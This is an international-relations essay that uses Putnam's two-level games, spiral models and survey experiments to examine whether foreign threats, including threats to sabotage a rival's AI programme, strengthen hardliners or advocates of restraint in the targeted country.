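# Do foreign threats strengthen hardliners in the country they target?

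## Two-level games, hardliners and the question about threats

Governments sometimes threaten a rival to stop it from building something such as a nuclear bomb, an enrichment plant or a missile force. People in the threatened country already disagree about the programme. Some officials want it almost regardless of the consequences, while others would accept limits, either outright or in exchange for something they want more. Scholars of international politics have long disputed whether foreign threats help the first group or the second, and much of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes and arms control.

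The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Suppose a state announces that it may sabotage a rival's AI project if the project goes too far. How would this public threat affect the standing of officials and scientists in the rival country who already wanted limits? China has people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members face challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

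A foreign threat could raise or lower the standing of officials who already favoured limits on their country's AI programme. It could rise because they can now tell their colleagues that an unlimited programme will bring cyberattacks or worse, which makes limits look better by comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* includes the optimistic premise behind this view, that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a dangerous project. But their standing could instead collapse, because a foreign adversary is now demanding what they had been recommending, and anyone who wants to keep building can call them its agents.

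The threat in this example is plausible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a deterrence regime in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The threat has to be open, because according to Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States must make clear that a destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. Military strikes have since entered the American debate too. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study by Jacob Stokes that raises the option of attacking Chinese data centres. The French trade site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling strikes the most dangerous option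 and the most likely to lead to war. A think tank's contingency planning is very different from a government's threat, though officials in Beijing may not draw that distinction.

### Putnam's model

Discussions of foreign pressure and domestic politics usually start with *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, an article by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988). The article opens with an economic summit held in Bonn in 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan agreed to pursue 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments then carried out nearly all of these commitments.

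Putnam found that officials in the German Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry had privately wanted a stimulus for months, but the Finance Ministry and the central bank stood in the way. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also favoured the policy, but he posed as reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed" into it, and outsiders assumed that the Germans had given in to foreigners. Japan's trade ministry and its allies similarly used American pressure against their own finance ministry, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. In each capital, a minority wanted the policy but needed foreign pressure to win.

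This picture of foreign pressure is about as favourable as possible, and it needs a caution. The governments at Bonn were allies, each got something in return, and none threatened to do damage.

To explain such episodes, Putnam described a leader as playing a "two-level game" at two tables. At Level I, governments bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each leader faces the people at home whose consent the agreement needs. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other. Putnam puts the levels in this order only for convenience, because leaders anticipate the reaction at home while they negotiate. A negotiator who expects to lose at home may never sign. Putnam's example is the secret arms-for-hostages dealing between the United States and Iran, which collapsed as soon as it became public.

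Putnam used "ratification" broadly to mean consent at Level II. It includes a US Senate vote on a treaty and any other formal or informal decision needed to put an agreement into effect. If a debtor government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund but labour unions withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed without a vote.

All the agreements that would survive this test make up a country's win-set. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose deals are placed on a scale from 0, meaning no limits on state Y's programme, to 100, meaning its complete dismantling. If state X can win approval at home for any deal of 40 or more, and Y's leader for any deal up to 60, then every deal from 40 to 60 is possible. If Y's army grows more suspicious and Y's ceiling drops to 50, the remaining deals are on average better for Y, because its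 leader can truthfully say that he can concede no more (the advantage of tied hands). But if the ceiling drops to 30, the win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

The people at Level II compare a deal with whatever would follow if there were no deal, which Putnam called "no-agreement", rather than with the deal they would have liked. Putnam stressed that ratification is a vote up or down, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. He quotes an American congresswoman who defended a tax bill she disliked by saying that the choice was "between this bill and the death of tax reform."

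It follows that the less the people whose consent counts would lose from no-agreement, the smaller the win-set. This is the proposition that matters most for threats. The strongest case for threats is its converse, that raising the losses from no-agreement enlarges the win-set. If no-agreement used to mean that Y's programme continued, and now means that someone will disable it, a deal at 65 or 70 that Y's officials would once have rejected starts to look tolerable. Those who wanted limits all along can then win by pointing to the alternative, without changing anybody's values.

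But some groups in Y suffer more than others when talks fail, and Putnam insisted that at Level II the distribution of costs and benefits matters more than their national total. A ministry that runs an AI project loses a great deal if foreign hackers wreck it, but a security service that has spent years warning about foreign hackers may get a larger budget after the same attack. Putnam therefore advised aiming trade retaliation at the uncommitted, since committed free-traders and protectionists will vote as they always did, but a threat of sabotage is hard to target that precisely.

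Putnam also recognized the opposite danger. In a footnote he cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied decision-making in international crises. They warned that when an opponent's accommodating policy rests on a fragile soft-line coalition, careless coercion can bring that coalition down. Putnam called a domestic backlash against foreign pressure "negative reverberation" and thought it more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. His model therefore allows for both answers to the opening question. A threat can make no-agreement more damaging, but it can also change what people at Level II are willing to accept. The model does not predict which effect will be larger.

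Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor and hoped that others would turn it into a theory. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a volume he later edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, applied the idea to a wide range of negotiations. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenged it using archives of the Vietnam talks. For the question about threats, the two-level game is best treated as a useful vocabulary, since analysts who use it have to identify whose consent a leader needs and what those people stand to lose.

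### Leaders who will not comply and leaders who cannot

Agreements fail in two ways, and Putnam thought theorists had attended to only one of them. In voluntary defection, a leader who could keep a bargain chooses to cheat. In involuntary defection, a leader who meant to keep it cannot, because ratification has failed at home. For example, American negotiators in the trade talks of the 1960s agreed to give up a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. Similarly, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon about textiles.

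From outside, a leader who is cheating can look identical to one who was overruled at home. The cheat has every reason to blame his parliament or his generals, and Putnam noted that even analysts with time to study a case may struggle to tell the difference. A state that makes threats may therefore not know whether a harsher one would help. Suppose it has warned a rival to stop a project and the project continues. If the rival's leader is cheating, a harsher threat might change his mind. If he tried to stop the project and his own army overruled him, a harsher threat is aimed at the wrong person and may well take away whatever support he had left. Leaders are more likely to be overruled when the win-set is smaller, so a threat that shrinks it makes a rival less able to comply even when its leader wants to.

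### When interests cross borders

Putnam drew another distinction that bears on AI. On some issues, all the domestic factions want the same thing and differ only in how much they will risk to get it. He counted the strategic arms talks between Washington and Moscow among these. No American senator would have objected that a treaty cut Soviet missiles too deeply, but hawks and doves disagreed about how hard to push at the risk of the talks breaking down. In this kind of conflict, a negotiator finds few allies in the other country, and division at home mostly makes agreement harder.

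On other issues, people within the same country want different things. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty in 1919 because they thought it too harsh on Germany, and others because they thought it too lenient. In 1978, German unions wanted the same stimulus that foreigners were demanding from the German government. On such issues, division within a country can help, because a foreign negotiator may have what Putnam called "silent allies" there.

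He showed why with a numerical example in which a country can accept deal A or deal B only if a majority prefers it to no agreement. In the divided version of the country, 45 percent like A but would rather have no deal than B, and another 45 percent like B but would rather have no deal than A. The last 10 percent prefer B to A, and either to no deal. Each deal then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so both are in the win-set. In the united version, 90 percent like A and would rather have no deal than B, while the same 10 percent would take either. Now A passes unanimously and B gets only 10 percent, so a foreign government that wants B could get it only from the divided country.

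A dispute over limits on AI can be one of two kinds of conflict, depending on what people think they are arguing about. If the subject is which country will lead, nearly everyone in Beijing wants fewer limits on China and more on the United States, nearly everyone in Washington wants the reverse, and the dispute within each capital is between hawks and doves. If the subject is whether anyone can control very capable systems, a worried scientist in one capital may want the same rule as a worried scientist in the other, and want it for both countries. An open threat of sabotage probably shifts the argument from the second kind towards the first, because the officials who receive it must now decide whether to yield to a rival. The scientist's original reason for caution is still as good as before, but the officials are no longer discussing it.

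### Ratification without elections

Little of this requires a democracy. Putnam's example was Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The model requires only some way to compare different forms of power, such as a general's objection and a legislator's vote. In *The Six-Party Talks*, Roesch argues that Putnam left the idea of ratification underdeveloped, and treats every government as the agent of some domestic principal, who can differ from place to place and change over time.

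In a one-party state, ratification means the consent of whoever could block a policy or quietly withhold resources from it: the top party leadership, the military command, the security services and, for a technical programme, the ministries and companies that run it. In a theocracy, the clerical leadership stands above the elected officials who negotiate. Iran has a president and a parliament, but a president who brings home an agreement also needs the Supreme Leader's approval and must contend with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military and security force with large business interests. In either system, a refusal may leave no public trace. For example, inspectors may find a gate locked, or officials may keep a budget line that was supposed to be cut.

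Autocrats tend to have more room to negotiate than elected leaders. Putnam reasoned that a leader with more freedom from domestic groups has a larger win-set but can less credibly claim at the bargaining table that people at home would reject a deal. A Yugoslav diplomat said of a disputed border settlement that Tito's government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to. Where one person dominates, his own opinion becomes the main obstacle or the main opening, since in Putnam's model the chief negotiator can veto even deals that would pass at home. Those who want limits must then persuade him rather than assemble a majority, and this leaves them exposed if he starts to doubt their loyalty.

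### Who counts as a hardliner

In the cases that follow, hardliners are people in a government or elite who oppose limits on a contested programme and distrust agreements with the rival. Advocates of restraint are people in the same elite who favour limits or a negotiated deal. Many writers call them moderates, but that word suggests that their politics are moderate in general, and the definition here covers only their position on the programme. A general who wants to cap an expensive weapon so that he can buy more tanks is an advocate of restraint, and so is a secret policeman who fears that an AI system might escape the party's control, whether or not they like the West or free elections.

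The labels need care because outsiders usually apply them, often on thin evidence. Putnam reported that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's capitals, even though these were friendly governments with free newspapers. Snyder and Diesing found that decision-makers in crises seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. Leaders also have a motive to mislead, since a negotiator can gain by saying that he is the reasonable one and that his rivals at home are far worse, whether or not they are. Sometimes leaders instead appear less willing to compromise than they are. In 1978, Schmidt's public statements placed him among the German government's opponents of a stimulus, and most of the American officials negotiating with him did not understand his strategy.

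## How a foreign threat can strengthen hardliners or weaken them

Putnam called it "reverberation" when foreign pressure changes the balance of opinion at home. He thought such pressure more often helps people who already wanted what the foreigners want, and he gave two possible reasons. The first is prudence. A country that depends on others suffers if it offends them, and the firms and banks with the most business abroad tend to care most about this. The second is persuasion. When officials are unsure what to do, a message from abroad can win over the undecided and encourage a minority. One German who was slow to support the 1978 stimulus explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had eventually supported the idea.

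If positive reverberation is at work, some officials who opposed limits before the pressure should support them afterwards and give the foreign view as a reason, at least in private. Threats probably persuade few officials in this way. Putnam expected persuasion to work mostly between countries with close relations, and more often in economic talks than in military ones. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's laboratory has to rely on the rival's officials accepting limits out of prudence.

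Putnam used cognitive balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their attitudes consistent, to explain why negative reverberation, or backlash, is more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. If an enemy recommends a cap on a programme, people may start to see the cap as serving the enemy. Opinion should then turn against that specific demand, even among people who would have accepted it a month earlier. Advocates of restraint might also stop using the foreign power's vocabulary, or begin every speech by denouncing that power.

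Putnam thought the negative form was probably rarer, because governments tend to avoid public pressure when they recognise that it will backfire. If he was right about this selection effect, most of the threats that historians can count are ones that somebody expected to work, and their success rate would overstate how well a threat would work against a rival picked at random. But governments can only avoid a backlash they foresee, and Putnam himself thought they were bad at reading each other's politics. Governments also make threats to please their own voters, or because everything else has failed. Threats made as a last resort would cluster in the hardest disputes, and the record would then understate how well threats work.

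A backlash can be hard to recognise even afterwards. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund demanded austerity from Italy and met strong opposition from unions and left-wing parties. Its negotiator then consulted the unions and the left's leaders directly and rewrote the proposal to focus on long-term investment, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version until a quarrel between their moderate and doctrinaire factions ended that support. This looks like a backlash that better diplomacy calmed for a while, but Putnam also cites Luigi Spaventa, who argued that the unions and the Communists had favoured austerity anyway and that the Fund's demands helped them deal with their own members.

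### A worked example

A single threat can have both effects at once, so their relative size matters. On the earlier scale, from 0 (no limits on State B's programme) to 100 (a full halt), State A needs at least 40 and B's governing coalition accepts anything up to 60. If A threatens to disable the programme, having no deal becomes worse for B. That alone would raise the most B's coalition would accept from 60 to 75.

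But the threat also angers people whose consent B's leader needs. If the backlash lowers the ceiling by 25 points, to 50, a deal is still possible, but the midpoint of the available range has fallen from 50 to 45, so A can expect worse terms than if it had kept quiet. If the backlash lowers the ceiling by 40 points, to 35, the ceiling is below A's minimum and there is no deal.

More generally, B's ceiling after the threat is 75 minus the backlash. A gains only if the backlash is smaller than 15. If the backlash is between 15 and 35, a deal is still possible, but on terms that favour B more than before. If it is above 35, the talks fail. An official in A who sees B sign at 45 may well credit the threat, although A might have got 50 without it.

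One effect may also outlast the other. Putnam warned that rallying people behind a hard position can change their attitudes irreversibly and make a later compromise harder. Suppose A withdraws its threat after the smaller backlash. The 15 points disappear at once, but if the anger remains, B's ceiling is 60 minus 25, or 35. In that case, a deal that was possible before the threat is no longer possible after A withdraws it.

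The example assumes that A's minimum stays at 40, but A may raise it. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser models a state that chooses a demand, knowing that its target will either accept or fight. He finds that greater military power encourages states to make riskier demands, so stronger states may fail more often. If A's confidence in its threat leads it to insist on 55, even the smaller backlash ends the talks.

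Sechser's opening case is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a revised border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He believed the Finns would not dare to resist, and he barely reduced his demands, though larger demands gave them more reason to stand firm. He eventually got more territory than he had first demanded, but only through a war that killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

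### Why a leader might cultivate hardliners

When the backlash leaves B's ceiling at 50, B's leader may be pleased, because his hands are tied. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the classic account of how this can help a bargainer. He imagined a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and cannot get it cancelled, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

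Politicians can do something similar with public opinion. Schelling described union officials who want a wage of $2, expect an offer of $1.60, and stir up their members until no official could accept less than $2 and keep his post. He thought governments often make public statements before a negotiation to stir up the public so that it will not accept concessions. A foreign threat makes this easier. B's leader can put the threat on the front pages, give the hardliners airtime, and then point to them when A asks for more. This can work very well. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, the weak Italian government warned that it could lose an election unless it got something. The British negotiator recalled that it played this card two or three times and that "it almost always took a trick."

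The danger is that the ceiling may not stop at 50. Schelling pointed out that neither side can be sure how strong such a commitment is, that both may commit at the same time, and that the other side may be unable to meet the resulting position. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, doubts that states behave this way when they make threats. He argues that they prefer to stay free to avoid a costly war. His argument concerns threats to fight rather than refusals to concede, but a leader who fears sabotage has a similar reason to leave himself a way out.

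If a leader is cultivating hardliners to help him bargain, they should get louder when he wants better terms and quieter when he wants to sign. If they keep attacking him after he signs, they are a real constraint on him, whether or not he helped create it.

Putnam points out that an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily plead domestic opposition. If the ruler of a one-party state truthfully says that his generals will accept nothing above 35, A's negotiators will probably assume that he is bluffing and threaten him again. To convince them, he may have to make a visible sacrifice, such as dismissing the official who argued for a deal. That official would then lose his job even if nobody in B had changed their mind about the programme.

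### Rallies, windfalls and symbols

A foreign threat or attack can raise support for whoever governs. This rally effect differs from a backlash against a particular demand, because people who rally may have no opinion about the programme in dispute. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) suggests that aggressive public messages from abroad can increase the domestic rewards leaders get for escalating a crisis.

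A rally helps whoever is in office, who may not be a hardliner. Putnam noted that popular leaders find it easier to win approval for agreements, and he quoted members of the United Auto Workers who would go along with a profit-sharing plan they neither understood nor agreed with because their leader, Walter Reuther, wanted it. A president who favours limits could in principle use a rally to win support for them. But if the leader is more hardline than his followers, the same popularity lets him refuse a deal they would have accepted. Advocates of restraint probably suffer most when they are outside the government, because criticising it during a rally sounds disloyal. If this mechanism is at work, the leader's support should rise even among people who dislike his other policies, his critics should go quiet, and the effect should fade as the danger does.

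A foreign threat can also bring lasting gains to security services. A threat of sabotage justifies hiring guards, vetting scientists and monitoring their foreign contacts, and the services that do this work receive money and powers they would otherwise have had to fight for. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that when people value the domestic consequences of a conflict, the conflict is less harmful to them on balance and cooperation becomes harder. In extreme cases, a faction may even want the foreign power to carry out its threat. During a conflict in Cuba, Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send in troops if anyone raided American property. Both Cuban factions thought an intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans.

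A foreign threat can help hardliners by giving them a justification for repression. Jervis argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that a benign international environment was incompatible with Stalin's primary objective of maintaining repression and absolute power at home. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his own role and the Communist Party's control of every part of life. But a ruler who needs enemies that badly can exaggerate or invent them, so a real threat may add little. A real threat should matter more where the security service still has to persuade someone, such as a finance ministry that controls its budget or an undecided leader.

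If a foreign threat helps hardliners gain larger budgets and police powers, researchers should find that spending rises after the threat rather than before it, that officials cite the threat when they arrest people with foreign contacts, and that the beneficiaries resist a settlement that would remove the danger. The IRGC's profits from sanctions on Iran raise a similar question about who gains from foreign pressure.

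A threatened programme can also become a symbol of national identity. The argument may shift from what an enrichment plant costs, or whether the country needs one, to whether foreigners can tell the country what to build. That dispute is harder to settle by compromise. Officials can cut a budget by a third, but if they give up a third of what they have called a national right, they seem to have given up the right. In the worked example, B's ceiling might fall almost to zero for any limit that looks like a foreign demand, while the same limit remained acceptable if B announced it as its own decision.

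Putnam described part of this process as politicisation. When an issue becomes politically charged, it draws in people who are less worried about failing to reach an agreement, and they make the win-set smaller. He thought this had reduced flexibility on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations.

If a programme has become a symbol, people who never cared about it, including some of the government's opponents, should start to defend it and keep defending it even when its practical value is in doubt. This is difficult to test because a leader who wants public opinion to limit the concessions he can make has good reason to promote the symbol himself. The resulting speeches and rallies would look much like those that arose without his encouragement.

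### The spiral model

The effects described so far occur inside the threatened country, but in Jervis's spiral model something similar happens in both countries, and each side's reaction sets off the other's. The model starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right that the fleet was aimed at them but overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

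Jervis traced such reactions to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own arms alarm other states, so they treat the other side's response as proof of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson implied that a Soviet objection to the NATO treaty would be a sign of guilt. He told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues.

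*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes how two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. One state punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The other, angered or frightened, adopts wider aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more.

A foreign threat can strengthen hardliners without changing anyone's mind. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that a military policy can also affect an adversary by shifting the balance of power between its domestic factions. When country A threatens country B, the people in B who predicted A's hostility can point to it, and they win arguments and offices they would previously have lost. What they do in office then helps the hardliners in A.

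For example, Glaser cites the historian Raymond Garthoff, who reports that American supporters of MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology. The Soviets saw the American MIRVs as an increased threat. Jervis recounts an argument that President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet danger to convince the American public that a wartime ally had become an adversary. Once the public was alarmed, leaders knew they would suffer politically if they tried to reduce tensions.

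A threat of sabotage does not fit the spiral model perfectly. The British navy frightened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to, but a government that threatens sabotage wants to cause alarm, so its rival is right to be alarmed. If the rival misjudges anything, it is more likely to be the conditions of the threat. Officials in A may believe B knows it will be safe if it keeps its programme within limits, while B's hardliners argue that A will attack in any case. If A does intend to cripple B, the hardliners are right and better understanding would not help much. A lecture note from another MIT OpenCourseWare course uses "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and separates them from "tragic" spirals that come from security competition.

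In a spiral, one would expect hardliners in each country to quote those in the other, and each government to justify new measures by citing its rival's last one. But Jervis cautioned that behaviour alone seldom reveals motive, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Scholars need archives to see whether leaders were privately afraid.

The archives Jervis used in 2001 give the model only partial support. Soviet pressure on Turkey and Iran had backfired. Nikita Khrushchev told a closed meeting of the Central Committee in 1957 that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven the two countries "into the embraces of the U.S.A. and England", and Jervis thought this was almost certainly correct. But he doubted that reassurance would have improved relations with Stalin much, because Stalin regarded the capitalist powers as inevitably hostile and needed them as enemies.

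A state can also make the opposite mistake. In what scholars call the deterrence model, it makes concessions in the hope of better behaviour, but the other side takes them as weakness and demands more. Jervis gave Britain's treatment of Hitler as an example. British leaders, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War, pursued a policy that would have suited a Germany with limited grievances. The MIT OpenCourseWare note concludes that threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. Standing firm is more dangerous when the other side sincerely believes its claims are legitimate, even if they are not.

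Glaser argued that Jervis's two models overlook "insecure greedy" states, which want to expand and also fear attack. A government split between hardliners and advocates of restraint may resemble such a state. A threat that deters it from expanding may also make it more afraid of attack.

### How threats can help advocates of restraint

The best argument for threats also starts from divisions inside the target country. A coalition may stay united while a programme requires little sacrifice but split when it requires more, because some members wanted the programme much more than others. Snyder and Diesing, whose work on crisis decision-making Putnam relied on, found that top decision-makers disagreed in half of the crises they studied. They suggested that a compromise that suits a few waverers in a hardline majority may create a new majority. On this account, the threat gives the waverers a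 reason to leave the old coalition, but they also need an offer they can accept.

Jervis argued that a threat can restrain its target only if the threatening state can make a breakdown even worse for the target than being taken advantage of. Otherwise the target can refuse, and it will likely conclude that the threatening state is aggressive. When the condition holds, pressure can restrain even a very hardline government. Stalin did not need advocates of restraint around him to calculate risks, and Jervis notes that he held back mainly when he expected strong Western resistance.

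A threat can also give advocates of restraint better arguments. If they have warned for years that the programme will bring trouble from abroad, they can say they were right once the threat arrives, and their colleagues can agree without liking or trusting the foreigners. Putnam's example of a minority that uses foreign pressure to win an argument at home could then apply to pressure from an adversary too.

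Glaser thought moderates could benefit from another state's competitive policies if they persuaded their colleagues that those policies were a reaction to their own country's earlier actions. But he doubted that they could sustain this interpretation unless the other state soon reciprocated. If their country makes a first concession and the other state answers with another threat, hardliners have the simpler explanation that the other state is hostile whatever their country does.

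Evidence for these paths would include officials who supported the programme when it had few drawbacks but later abandoned it, internal papers that cite the threat as a reason to limit the programme, and new authority for negotiators. Timing matters because a concession that follows an election or a budget crisis may have little to do with the threat. Verification also matters because a government that appears to comply may have moved the work somewhere else.

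Even a very severe threat must come with an assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies. Sechser quotes Schelling's later statement that coercion requires arranging for the adversary to be "better off doing what we want". If B's officials expect A to sabotage the programme whether or not they accept limits, a deal gives them no protection from it. In the worked example, the threat then produces the backlash without the 15 points it was supposed to add.

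## What survey experiments show about public reactions to threats

Historical cases rarely show whether a threat changed anyone's mind, because governments tend to make threats when a dispute is already getting worse. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of people different accounts of a dispute and then asking everyone the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the accounts caused the difference.

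Most of these experiments measure public resolve, meaning how much loss or risk people say they would accept rather than back down. That is different from the power of hardliners inside a government. A leader can ignore an angry public, and officials can lose an argument over a programme the public has never heard of.

### An attack, a collision and a storm

Threats and force raise the harm a target can expect from resisting, so they should reduce its resolve. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call it provocation when resolve increases instead. Polling on American wars mostly supports the first expectation, since public support tends to fall as casualties rise. But there are also many apparent historical cases of provocation, some without violence. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public was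 furious and supported a stronger military.

Dafoe and his co-authors explain this by reputation and honour. Coercion makes fighting a worse option for the targeted state, but it can also make backing down worse, because a state that yields once may invite further demands and its people may feel humiliated. Resolve increases when the prospect of backing down worsens more than the prospect of fighting. They use "reputation" for the more calculated concern and "honour" for the more emotional and cultural one, and they doubt that researchers can yet separate the two.

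Pearl Harbor illustrates other possible explanations. American support for war might have been rising anyway. Americans might always have been willing to fight for their position in Asia, and the attack only made it necessary. They might have learned from the attack that Japan was more ambitious or dangerous than they had thought. Or they might have been influenced by sunk costs, as people are when they spend more on a failing project because they have already spent so much.

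To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 1,761 Americans in February 2016 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a dispute between the United States and China over American military operations in the East China Sea. A fifth of them read nothing more. The rest read about one of four incidents:

- Chinese forces shoot down an American plane and kill the pilot.
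- A Chinese plane makes several dangerously close passes and hits an American plane, killing its pilot.
- A Chinese plane makes the same passes but narrowly misses.
- An American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm during a routine exercise.

The attack raised the share of respondents willing to use force from 40 to 64 percent. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 percent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27 to 38 percent. These effects were about six to ten times as large as the effect of telling respondents that the United States had the stronger, rather than the weaker, forces in the region.

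The attack also made China's intentions look more aggressive, so new information could explain part of the change. Comparing the two stories about close passes helps address this objection, because only luck separates the collision from the near miss. Respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions from both, but 58 percent supported force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss. Those who read about the collision were also more willing to accept economic losses, though the increases in their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were small and could be due to chance. The death in the storm had no detectable effect on any of the four measures, which counts against a general sunk-cost explanation.

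Respondents overall still cared most about avoiding a deadly conflict. But the attack and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. The evidence for concern about reputation was weaker.

This is strong evidence that killing someone can provoke the American public, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an open threat that has not yet hurt anyone. The closest comparison to such a threat is the near miss, where 46 percent supported force, compared with 40 percent of people who read about no incident. With roughly 350 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. Dafoe and colleagues suggest, based on their review of history, that incidents provoke more when they are fatal, public, explicit and intentional, and when nobody apologises. A declared policy of sabotaging a rival's laboratories would be public,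 explicit and intentional, even if nobody died.

### Chinese opinion and the cost of looking weak

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding people of recent events. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. They also approved more of restraint when the government linked it to future success.

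*Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) describes a survey of Chinese internet users conducted between October 2015 and March 2016. Respondents who were reminded of China's "national humiliation" by foreign powers between the 1840s and 1940s were more likely to approve of the government's current foreign policy. In separate experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and broken commitments led to substantial disapproval of the government, because people worried about China's international reputation.

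A foreign provocation can reduce public support for a leader instead of rallying people behind them. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, argue that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Their evidence comes from two survey experiments in China and a comparison of opinion before and after real American naval patrols.

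In one of the reminders Weiss describes, respondents read that American B-52 bombers had flown through an air zone that China claims over the East China Sea, and that Washington had ignored warnings about reconnaissance flights close to China, a pattern that had led to a 2001 collision and a Chinese pilot's death. Disapproval of the Chinese government increased. Two American patrols took place during the survey, on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, and approval of the government dipped after each one. Washington considered the patrols innocuous, but Chinese state media called them provocative.

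A leader who has lost approval because he looks weak has a reason to listen to hardliners, since following an official who recommends restraint may lower his approval further. But he has some control over this pressure, because his government decides how loudly to denounce a foreign action. If he wants to compromise, he can try to keep the action out of the news or describe it as minor.

A leader can also change how he presents a compromise. In 2015, Quek and Johnston surveyed people in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan for *Can China Back Down?*, to test how leaders could reduce public pressure against concessions. Their results suggest that leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, or by accepting United Nations mediation. Advocates of restraint in Beijing would therefore have arguments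 that some of the public accepts, even in a dispute with Japan.

### When news of foreign force lowered support for war

The best survey evidence that military pressure can make people more cautious comes from Chinese reactions to the war in Ukraine. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang 2024) reports two online experiments, one in June 2022 with 4,008 respondents and one in June 2023 with 3,193. The control group read a news item about a Chinese festival. Other groups read about the invasion, alone or with information about Western sanctions or Western military measures. The texts came from reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

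News of the invasion alone raised support for using force against Taiwan by about eight percentage points in both experiments. In the control group, slightly under half of respondents supported force in 2022 and around 57 percent did in 2023, but the researchers had changed the question's wording. When people also read about Western military measures, support was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. Information about economic sanctions had a weaker effect.

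Western military action thus cancelled an increase in support for force but did not make the Chinese public more peaceful than before. In 2023 the researchers asked separately about an outright invasion of Taiwan and about lesser military coercion, such as limited campaigns on the island's outskirts. Information about Western military measures reduced the extra support for invasion but had little effect on support for coercion.

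These results support the case for pressure but complicate its assumption that threats work by making a policy more costly. In this experiment, people's beliefs about military and economic costs explained less than 5 percent of the invasion's effect on support for force. Beliefs about the chance of military success mattered more, as did the belief that peaceful solutions were not feasible. Aksoy and colleagues note that earlier work by Weiss and Dafoe also found no effect of military costs on Chinese approval of foreign policy. If the same holds for a technology programme, a threat should reduce support more by convincing people the programme will fail than by making it expensive.

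The Western measures were aimed at Russia, so Chinese readers could conclude that invasions are difficult without feeling that anyone had challenged China. A direct American threat would give them the same reason for caution but also a reason to feel insulted. The experiment cannot show which would matter more.

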